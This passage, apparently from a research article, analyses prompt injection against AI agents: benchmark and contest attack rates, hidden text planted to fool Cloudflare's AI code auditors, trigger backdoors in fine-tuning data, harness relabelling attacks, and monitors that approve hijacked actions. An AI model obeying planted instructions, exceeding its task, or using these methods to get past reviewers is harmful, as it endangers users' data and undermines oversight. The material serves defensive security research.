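The other kinds of defence mostly failed as well. Against two defences that change the prompt, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while attacks found by search succeeded more than 95% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model behind the four classifiers, search attacks got past three of them at least 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

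These results are limited because all three trained defences learned from attacks prepared before training. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, models became meaningfully robust only when an attacker generated new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack it generated. OpenAI's IH-Challenge and GPT-Red do use such an attacker, so we can't assume that the 96% for Meta SecAlign applies to them.

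However, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

### Why fixed tests understate failure

A fixed test usually gives the attacker one text per case, while the search could try up to 800. Some of the rise from 5% to 96% must therefore come from the number of tries, and the comparison doesn't show how much came from revising the text. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, because a real attacker can both make many tries and revise the text.

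Fixed tests also become easier over time because developers train on the published attacks or similar ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

A fixed test also discards information that an attacker would use. If an agent considers a hostile request and then rejects it, the test records only that the attack failed. An attacker watching the agent would learn which part of the text had nearly worked.

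Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an Auto Mode in which an automatic check replaces the user's approval of each command. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and that none of the attacks succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this product, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

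Rehberger arranged the material in his attack so that the model would run his code by completing the user's task in a reasonable way. Ranking instructions offers little protection against this kind of attack, because the material contains no hostile instruction.

Attacks by the user show a similar gap, with exceptions. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker could rephrase and escalate. GPT-5.4 failed 2.7% of the time against single prompts and 24.7% in conversations, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 3.6% to 16.2%, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. But all three of Amazon's models did better in conversations than against single prompts. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*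 (2026) describes attack strategies such as role-play and reframing a refusal, which are closer to jailbreaks than to injections in tool output.

### Anthropic's tests of its agents

Anthropic releases its models with system cards, long reports on each model's abilities and risks. Recent cards give prompt injection results with and without safeguards outside the model. The next table collects 2026 figures as reported by VentureBeat, the same outlet's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, and thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The rows for one attempt and for 200 attempts measure different things.

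| Model | Setting | How success is counted | Other safeguards | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Within 200 attempts | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | One attempt | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Within 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Within 200 attempts | On | 57.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Browser | Per attempt | Off | 50.7% |
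| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Per attempt | Off | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Per attempt | On | 0.5% |
| Mythos Preview | Browser | Per attempt | Off | 5.9% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | Per attempt | Off | 3.7% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | Any success in 129 scenarios | On | 0% |

The summary of Opus 5's results doesn't specify whether the 3.7% is per attempt or per scenario. It is probably per attempt, because no whole number of scenarios out of 129 gives 3.70% (four would be 3.10% and five 3.88%). If so, and if the attacks were comparable, the rate without safeguards fell more than eightfold between Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Opus 5 in July.

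How often attacks succeed depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but when it controlled a graphical interface, an attack usually succeeded within 200 attempts. A company that quotes only the coding figure would mislead a customer who wants an agent to use a browser.

The figures for 200 attempts may come from only 14 scenarios, since the two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 after rounding. If so, the safeguards' apparent benefit comes from three scenarios.

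The tested attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, which is a strong result against those attacks. But even for attacks of the same kind, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

### Gray Swan's benchmark

Gray Swan is a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI models and turns the attacks into benchmarks. In late 2025, it tested Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls "very strong". These succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after 100 would have been about 99%, so the cases must have varied in difficulty. Attacks on rival models succeeded up to 92% of the time.

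A newer benchmark has 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces. It replaced an older one on which Claude models had reached nearly perfect scores, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, so results on the two can't be compared. Anthropic helped develop the new benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI security institutes.

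The first seven results below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, as reported in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and on thespacelab.tv. The last three come from Gray Swan's tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Published in | Broken within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
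| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's system card | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's system card | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's system card | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's system card | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic's system card | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's system card | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's system card | 20.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 2.3% |
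| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's tracker | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 94.3% |

When attackers had a single attempt, the failure rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. It is unclear from these summaries whether safeguards outside the model were on.

The two sources probably used different versions of the test. Opus 5's 2.0% would put it ahead of both Gemini models, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* places Claude models just behind them, and its changelog mentions a version 2.0. The ranking within each source is therefore more informative than a ranking across both.

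UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the tracker's rate as the chance of a compromise across 15 different attacks, so it is a fixed test with several tries. The attacks are stronger than most because skilled people wrote them while adapting to real models, but nobody revises them against the model being scored.

OpenAI has published less varied results. According to VentureBeat, its system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, the links to outside services such as email. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, where the hostile text comes from a third party, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Indirect injection therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often. These scores shouldn't be ranked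 alongside Gray Swan's rates, which are measured within 15 attempts.

### Public competitions

In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in a Gray Swan contest. The Decoder reports that more than 62,000 succeeded, about 3.4%, and that every system broke its own rules at least once. The violations included unauthorised access to data and illegal financial transactions, so the total covers more than indirect injection.

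The organiser, Andy Zou, said in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. This makes an attack easier to prepare. Although Bob can't watch a stranger's assistant read his email, he can buy access to the same model, or a similar one, and test and revise the email there before he sends it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that dealt only with indirect injection. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and compromised every model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). To win, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the final reply. For example, an attack would count if it made an assistant forward the inbox and then report only the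 meeting time. This is harder than plain hijacking, and more realistic because users often look only at the reply.

Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its contests for agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. In a challenge that November, attacks succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the lowest rate, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the highest. The contests collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so these aren't rates for injections alone.

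Success rates per attempt depend heavily on who takes part. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a classifier called PromptGuard, and 23.8% succeeded with it. The people who attempted the two versions probably differed in skill or reused texts that had already worked, since the classifier is unlikely to have helped attackers that much. In another scenario, the success rate against GPT-5 rounded to 0.0% of submissions, although participants beat every challenge.

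### How much of the improvement comes from role-weighting?

Nobody can tell from the published results for commercial models how much role training affects failure rates, because a company may also change the general training, the amount of reasoning and the safeguards around the model between generations. Anthropic's browser safeguards, for example, include probes that check what the model reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions.

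The figures with safeguards off measure the model alone. For Opus 4.8 in the browser, safeguards cut the attack success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, so most of the protection in that product came from outside the model. For Opus 5, the rate was 3.7% even without safeguards. But the figures without safeguards still don't isolate the effect of role-weighting, because a model can also resist an injection by recognising a typical attack or by refusing harmful actions whoever asks.

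The comparison between Llama 3.3 70B and Meta SecAlign is much cleaner, because they differ only in SecAlign's additional training, and it gives the most discouraging result. But it covers one older open model and a method that doesn't train against an adapting attacker, so it can't show how much of the robustness of Opus 5 or GPT-6 Sol comes from better training methods.

### Falling rates and cheap retries

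On an optimistic reading, training and safeguards are steadily making injection harder. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and found this more exciting than its other scores. The Decoder went further with the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The trend in the browser tests supports Cherny, as does the drop in attackers' success rate within 15 attempts, from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. Progress varies across companies, however, and GPT-5.6 Sol was at most one percentage point better than GPT-5.5.

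Progress may not have been steady within Anthropic's models either. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes by hugobowne, gives single-attempt attack success rates of about 18% for Opus 4.6 and 0.1% for Mythos Preview on Gray Swan's older benchmark. If Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7% came from the same test, Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5.

Nasr and colleagues judge a defence by the strongest attack on it, not by an average over known attacks. David C of the NCSC doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. After OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem. The Decoder reports that in December 2025 OpenAI admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

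Retrying is especially easy in indirect injection. If Bob sends the same kind of email to 10,000 people whose assistants fail 0.2% of the time, he can expect about 20 successes, compared with 50 at Opus 4.8's rate of 0.5%. The lower rate reduces the harm, but Bob needs only one inbox with something valuable in it. These figures also assume that his email is no better than the average attack in the benchmark, whereas he would normally test it before sending it.

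A model that scores well can also soon prove vulnerable to new kinds of attack. About three months after Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, role-spoofing attacks by Edelman and colleagues succeeded against the model in 29.7% of cases when the application did not escape the tool output. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the two best models on Gray Swan's tracker. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, and its claim to have the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Carbon conflicts with the 2.5% attack success rate that Gray Swan reports for that model.

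Bruce Schneier, a security writer, takes a middle position. He thinks preventing prompt injection in general is impossible but defences are improving in specific cases. The evidence fits this view best. Models have become much harder to hijack with known attacks, but few published tests let strong attackers adapt to the newest models.

### An attack on Cloudflare's code reviewers

Criminals already use indirect injection. Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on its network, uses language models to look for malicious scripts. In March 2026, its researchers found live scripts containing hidden text meant to make those models classify the scripts as harmless (*Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors*, 2026).

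Cloudflare then planted similar text in 100 scripts it knew were malicious or abusive and tested seven models on them. The effect varied widely between models, and some of the planted text made detection noticeably worse. Because Cloudflare had found the original scripts, the incident is evidence that attackers try this, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data may not need a sophisticated injection. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) altered 2% of the examples used to fine-tune three small open models, so that the models learned to obey any instruction accompanied by a secret trigger. They then gave the models StruQ or SecAlign training. In a phishing test, injections with the trigger still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, whereas ordinary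 injections succeeded at most 0.4% of the time after SecAlign training. The attacker needs access to data that the developer will use, for example through a public dataset or paid labelling work. A developer who tests only with ordinary injections would not detect the backdoor.

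## What can software outside the model enforce, and what is left to training?

A patient attacker can often find text that a trained model obeys, so developers also restrict what the model can do when it obeys. These restrictions are enforced by the application, which runs the functions the model calls.

### Permissions

The simplest way for software to enforce a boundary is to withhold a function from the model. An email assistant without a send function can't send mail, even if an injection takes over the model completely.

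Most people want an assistant that can answer mail, though, and an assistant with a send function can send anything to anyone unless the developer also limits how it uses the function. *Kairos* (2026) describes some systems with written rules about functions and their arguments, such as allowing mail only to company addresses, and others in which a language model derives the rules from the task.

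Progent, as summarised in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), uses the user's request to generate a policy that grants only the privileges the task needs, then enforces it on every later function call. If the user asks to hear the latest email, the policy could allow only reading email. The model writing the policy can make mistakes, but Bob's email can't cause them, because the model writes the policy before the email is opened.

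Permissions limit damage by making the agent less general. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) recommends a 2025 paper by 11 researchers whose designs explicitly trade an agent's ability to solve arbitrary tasks for better security.

### How CaMeL handles the email assistant

Permissions alone can't distinguish a message the user wanted to send from one an attacker wanted sent. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

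In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues extended this idea in CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind whose name stands for Capabilities for Machine Learning. After two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress", Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as an exception. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

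1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan, which is a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. Only the interpreter can call functions.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as a name or a summary.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from (its sources) and who may see it (its readers). Before each function call, it checks these records against a policy and allows or denies the call.

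If the user asks the email assistant to read out the latest email, the plan might be:

```
email = read_latest_email()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this email", email)
show_user(summary)
```

Bob's order to forward the inbox reaches only the quarantined model. Even if it fools that model completely, the worst result is a bad summary, because the plan has no line that forwards mail and nothing Bob writes can add one. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity. The untrusted text can at most influence which branch of the plan runs, if there are any.

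Fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect the values that pass through it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Carol's address in Bob's email and send her the budget. If Bob gives his own address as Carol's, the plan runs exactly as written and the budget goes to Bob.

The records of sources and readers are there to stop this. When the interpreter computes a value z from x and y, the usual rule for such records is

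sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

where ∪ means everything in either set. A summary of the budget and Bob's email would therefore have both as sources, and only people allowed to see both could read it. A policy for the send function might allow a message only if every recipient is among the readers of its contents. Bob isn't a reader of the budget, so the interpreter refuses to send it to him. It can also ask the user to confirm, according to TechSpot.

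The policy determines how many legitimate actions are allowed. Under the rule about readers, the system would send the budget if Bob had given Carol's real address and she was allowed to see it. ROPE, another design in *Evolution Under Fire*, allows a sensitive value only if it comes from the user, a source the user explicitly authorised or an authoritative user record. It would block Carol's real address too, unless the user had authorised Bob's email as a source.

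CaMeL comes much closer to a reference monitor than a trained model does. Every function call goes through the interpreter, and no email can rewrite the interpreter's code. It least satisfies the requirement that a reference monitor be verifiable. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found several errors in how CaMeL tracks values. For example, inserting an untrusted value into fixed text made the result count as trusted. The interpreter could also miss information that leaked through a step the plan had skipped. Unlike a model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted text, these errors have a definite cause that engineers can correct.

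### What the protection costs

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the public test of fixed injections, with its policy checks on and off. With the checks off, CaMeL still has some protection because it writes a plan in advance and keeps untrusted text away from the planner. They also tested RANDORI, an agent written in their own language, and used a proof checker to prove that the language's rules for tracking information are correct. The table shows how often each system completed the user's task when there was no attack.

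| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| RANDORI, checks on | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| RANDORI, checks on, no endorsements | Not reported | 54.2% |

Each figure comes from only 16 tasks, repeated three times, and most have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points or more. The drop from switching on CaMeL's policies is large enough to take seriously. The differences between RANDORI and CaMeL without policies are too small to favor either system, and RANDORI is ahead with GPT-5.2 but behind with MiMo-v2.5.

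With the policies off, 5 of the 622 completed attack runs against CaMeL (0.8%) succeeded. With them on, none did. The policies therefore prevented very few attacks in this test and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half, but the test probably understates their value. Garby and colleagues classified 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack as ones where the attack needs an action that would never appear in the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) likewise points out that earlier evaluations concentrated on actions outside the user's intent. An attacker who knew about the fixed plan would target the values instead, as Bob does with Carol's address.

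RANDORI completes more tasks partly because its plans can include endorsements, which are statements that a particular untrusted value may be used in a sensitive action. Endorsements are written before the agent reads any real data. Of 1,296 attacks, 2 succeeded, and both exploited the same task, in which the user tells the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it. The attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Without endorsements, RANDORI blocked the attack, but it would also have to refuse to pay a genuine bill.

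*SecureClaw* (2026) compares its own system, also called SecureClaw, with CaMeL and Progent on all of AgentDojo. It reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59 tasks, but at least 20 attacks got past Progent. *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL and Progent to the test, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

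Having to plan in advance hurts stronger models less. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without policies on industrial maintenance tasks shared by several agents. Adding it lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

### Where plans and policies run out

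An agent following a plan written in advance can't adapt to what it learns later. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most of the failed tasks. A CaMeL agent can take only the steps its planner anticipated, so unlike an ordinary agent, it can't add a search when it finds it needs one. In some tasks, one agent couldn't get data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The agent that had requested the data carried on because its plan didn't include a check for this.

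Some requests, such as "follow the installation steps in this file", let an untrusted text determine the actions. A planner can't list those steps without reading the file. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests without policies, the planner got around this by writing a program that would carry out whatever instructions it found in a file, with a branch for each available function. Because every branch was already in the plan, an attacker who controlled the file could choose any action without changing the plan.

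Somebody also has to write the policies. Writing one is fairly easy for a function that sends money, because its name and arguments show what it does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* explains why it is much harder for an agent that operates a screen. The effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer, so a rule about clicks alone can't distinguish closing a window from approving a payment.

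CaMeL checks its policies against one function call at a time, which makes some rules awkward to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. No single call breaks that rule. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it runs and can send it back to the planner for repair. This also avoids running a long plan that a policy would have stopped at the last step.

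A policy may also be incomplete or wrong, even if the software is guaranteed to enforce it. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) point out in the Microsoft paper *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do something outside its purpose.

Finally, an injection can do harm without causing a forbidden action. Bob's email could make the quarantined model report that the meeting is at noon, or that the user needs to call their bank on a certain number. The interpreter would correctly record that the summary came from Bob's email and show it to the user, since the user is allowed to read it. An application can display a warning about the source, but it can't check whether the summary is accurate. The original CaMeL evaluation showed the same limit. In one of the two attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful, the agent quoted planted hotel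 reviews word for word.

These designs also depend on replacing the planner, modifying the framework or controlling the loop that runs the model, as *Kairos* notes. A company that buys a finished agent may be unable to do any of these.

### When the software applies the wrong label

Role-weighting also depends on software outside the model, because the application assigns the roles. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens in coding agents when the application assigns roles wrongly. In these agents, the software around the model, called a harness, builds the model's input, runs its tools and stores information between steps.

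Role labels are less consistent than the theory of role-weighting assumes. OpenAI's Codex gives AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions for coding agents, the same rank as the user's messages, while the Kimi and OpenCode harnesses rank it above them. Text can also change rank when one agent delegates work to another, because the harness typically gives the second agent the task as a user message. If the first agent copied the task from a stranger's file, the stranger's words then have the user's authority.

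In one case, GPT-5.5 in Codex read a file containing a request to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. It inspected the server and refused. A second agent running the same model received the request as a delegated task and started the server, although the request was just as suspicious.

He and colleagues then tried 13 harmful objectives, such as stealing credentials or deleting a database, on six harnesses. The table compares the best of three known attacks, whose text stayed in tool output, with attacks whose text the harness moved into a user message. An objective counted as achieved if any of up to ten attempts worked.

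| Harness | Model | Achieved from tool output | Achieved after relabelling | Success per attempt, relabelling attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Kimi | Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |
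| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the label's effect, because He and colleagues designed the relabelling attacks for these harnesses but took the other attacks from earlier work. The server case isolates the label's effect better because the request stayed the same. He and colleagues also achieved all 13 objectives through saved goals and scheduled tasks, which some harnesses later return to the model as user messages.

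In these attacks, the model correctly reads a label that the harness got wrong, so there is no role confusion. In the earlier formula for attack success, c is the rate at which a model carries out a request from a real user, and d is the rate for a request it correctly identifies as coming from a tool. Once the harness has relabelled the text as the user's, the success rate is c, so training that lowered d does not protect against these attacks.

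He and colleagues go further and argue that role training adds to the harm, because it teaches the model to rely on whatever has a higher label. They didn't test this by comparing models with more and less of the training. Lowering d through training widens the gap between c and d, so a wrong label makes a bigger difference. But the harm after relabelling increases only if training also raises c. Training could plausibly do this by making the model more likely to follow its user's instructions without checking them, but nobody has measured whether it does.

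Training can still help at an earlier stage. The harness can't relabel anything until the first agent follows a suggestion in a file to delegate the work. Claude Code often didn't follow it, which is the main reason the attack's success rate per attempt is so much lower against Claude Code than against Codex. But the suggestion looks harmless, and training on obvious conflicts is least likely to catch this kind of injection.

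The same problem arises when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked the system to send a summary to a colleague. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the planted text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to a third agent, whose planner treated the request as trusted and added an email to the attacker.

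Multi-CaMeL gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a test of 949 fixed attacks on each of five models, again without policies, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defense, so for that model the test could measure only the drawbacks of the protection.

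A coding harness could apply the same principle by keeping a stranger's text marked as untrusted wherever it goes. He et al. didn't test this fix.

### What is left to training

Software can enforce a rule about recipients, amounts or sources much more easily than a rule about meaning. In the earlier example, an outsider asks for the release date from an assistant that must not share project details. A software policy can block all mail to outsiders, which prevents any reply, or allow it, which permits a leak. Only something able to interpret the sentence can tell whether "we look forward to seeing you in March" gives away the date.

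The right answer can also depend on the agent's job. Copty and colleagues give the example of a request to analyse an injected instruction, which is normal work for a security agent, whereas a travel agent that followed the same instruction would be misbehaving. They gave a detector a structured description of each agent's purpose and asked it to classify requests as legitimate, out of scope, abusive or malicious. Its average score across the four classes, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 79%, compared with 45% when it had only the agent's raw configuration. The description helped a great deal, but the detector still had to judge meaning and made many mistakes.

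Open-ended tasks depend on training for a similar reason. If the user wants the agent to follow a file's installation steps, any policy loose enough to allow the task also lets the file's author choose the agent's actions. Sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated part of the machine, can limit the damage. Inside the sandbox, the model still has to notice when a step has nothing to do with installing the software.

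Training is also the main protection for the content of an answer. In CaMeL, the quarantined model reads Bob's email with no tools to misuse, so the remaining danger is a false or incomplete summary. The most useful training for that model would teach it to treat Bob's order as part of the text, without obeying or omitting it. The planner needs less role training because it doesn't read the email, but it isn't always safe from attackers. *PACE* (2026) considers systems in which attackers write the tool descriptions that the planner reads.

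An agent that obeys fewer injections sends fewer bad actions to the checks outside the model. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 hostile emails and must ask the user before it sends anything. The user sees 300 improper requests if the assistant obeys 30% of the emails, but only five if it obeys 0.5%. People are much more likely to read five requests carefully than 300, so better training can make the confirmation step more effective.

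### Layers that fail together

The case for combining training with outer checks is that an attack then has to get past both. The chance that it does is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(check fails, given that the model failed)

If a model obeys 2% of injections and a check misses 5% of the resulting actions, 0.1% of attacks succeed. Training can therefore add to outside checks, and *PACE* describes it as compatible with the enforcement it applies outside the model. In a small example from tests by He and colleagues, a known attack from tool output succeeded against Qwen Code, but a separate review of the agent's actions then blocked it.

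This calculation assumes that the check is no more likely to fail when an injection has fooled the model. If the check misses 90% of the actions that result from successful injections, the combined rate is 1.8%, and the extra layer adds almost no protection.

Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each offer an automatic reviewer, a model that decides whether an action is safe and whether the user wanted it. None of the known attacks from tool output got past both the agent and the reviewer, but the relabelling attacks achieved all 13 objectives on all three harnesses. In the server case, the reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk but relied on the same false label as the agent and allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

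A check that shares the agent's training may also share its blind spots. OpenAI's output monitor, which used the same model it guarded, reduced the share of broken tasks only from 11.7% to 7.1%. Ordinary software can also share a weakness. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a control that approves one exact action after a faulty component has discarded the record of where the action's data came from, so the approval is genuine but made without that information.

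Developers should therefore choose layers that depend on different things. Role-weighting depends on the labels and on how the model interprets the text, and CaMeL depends on its records of where values came from. Withholding a function or blocking network access works without any of these. An agent with no network access can't upload a stolen file, even if its harness has labelled a stranger's instruction as the user's. Codex can run in a sandbox of this kind, but its reviewer can approve actions that need access outside it, and protection then depends on the reviewer's judgement.
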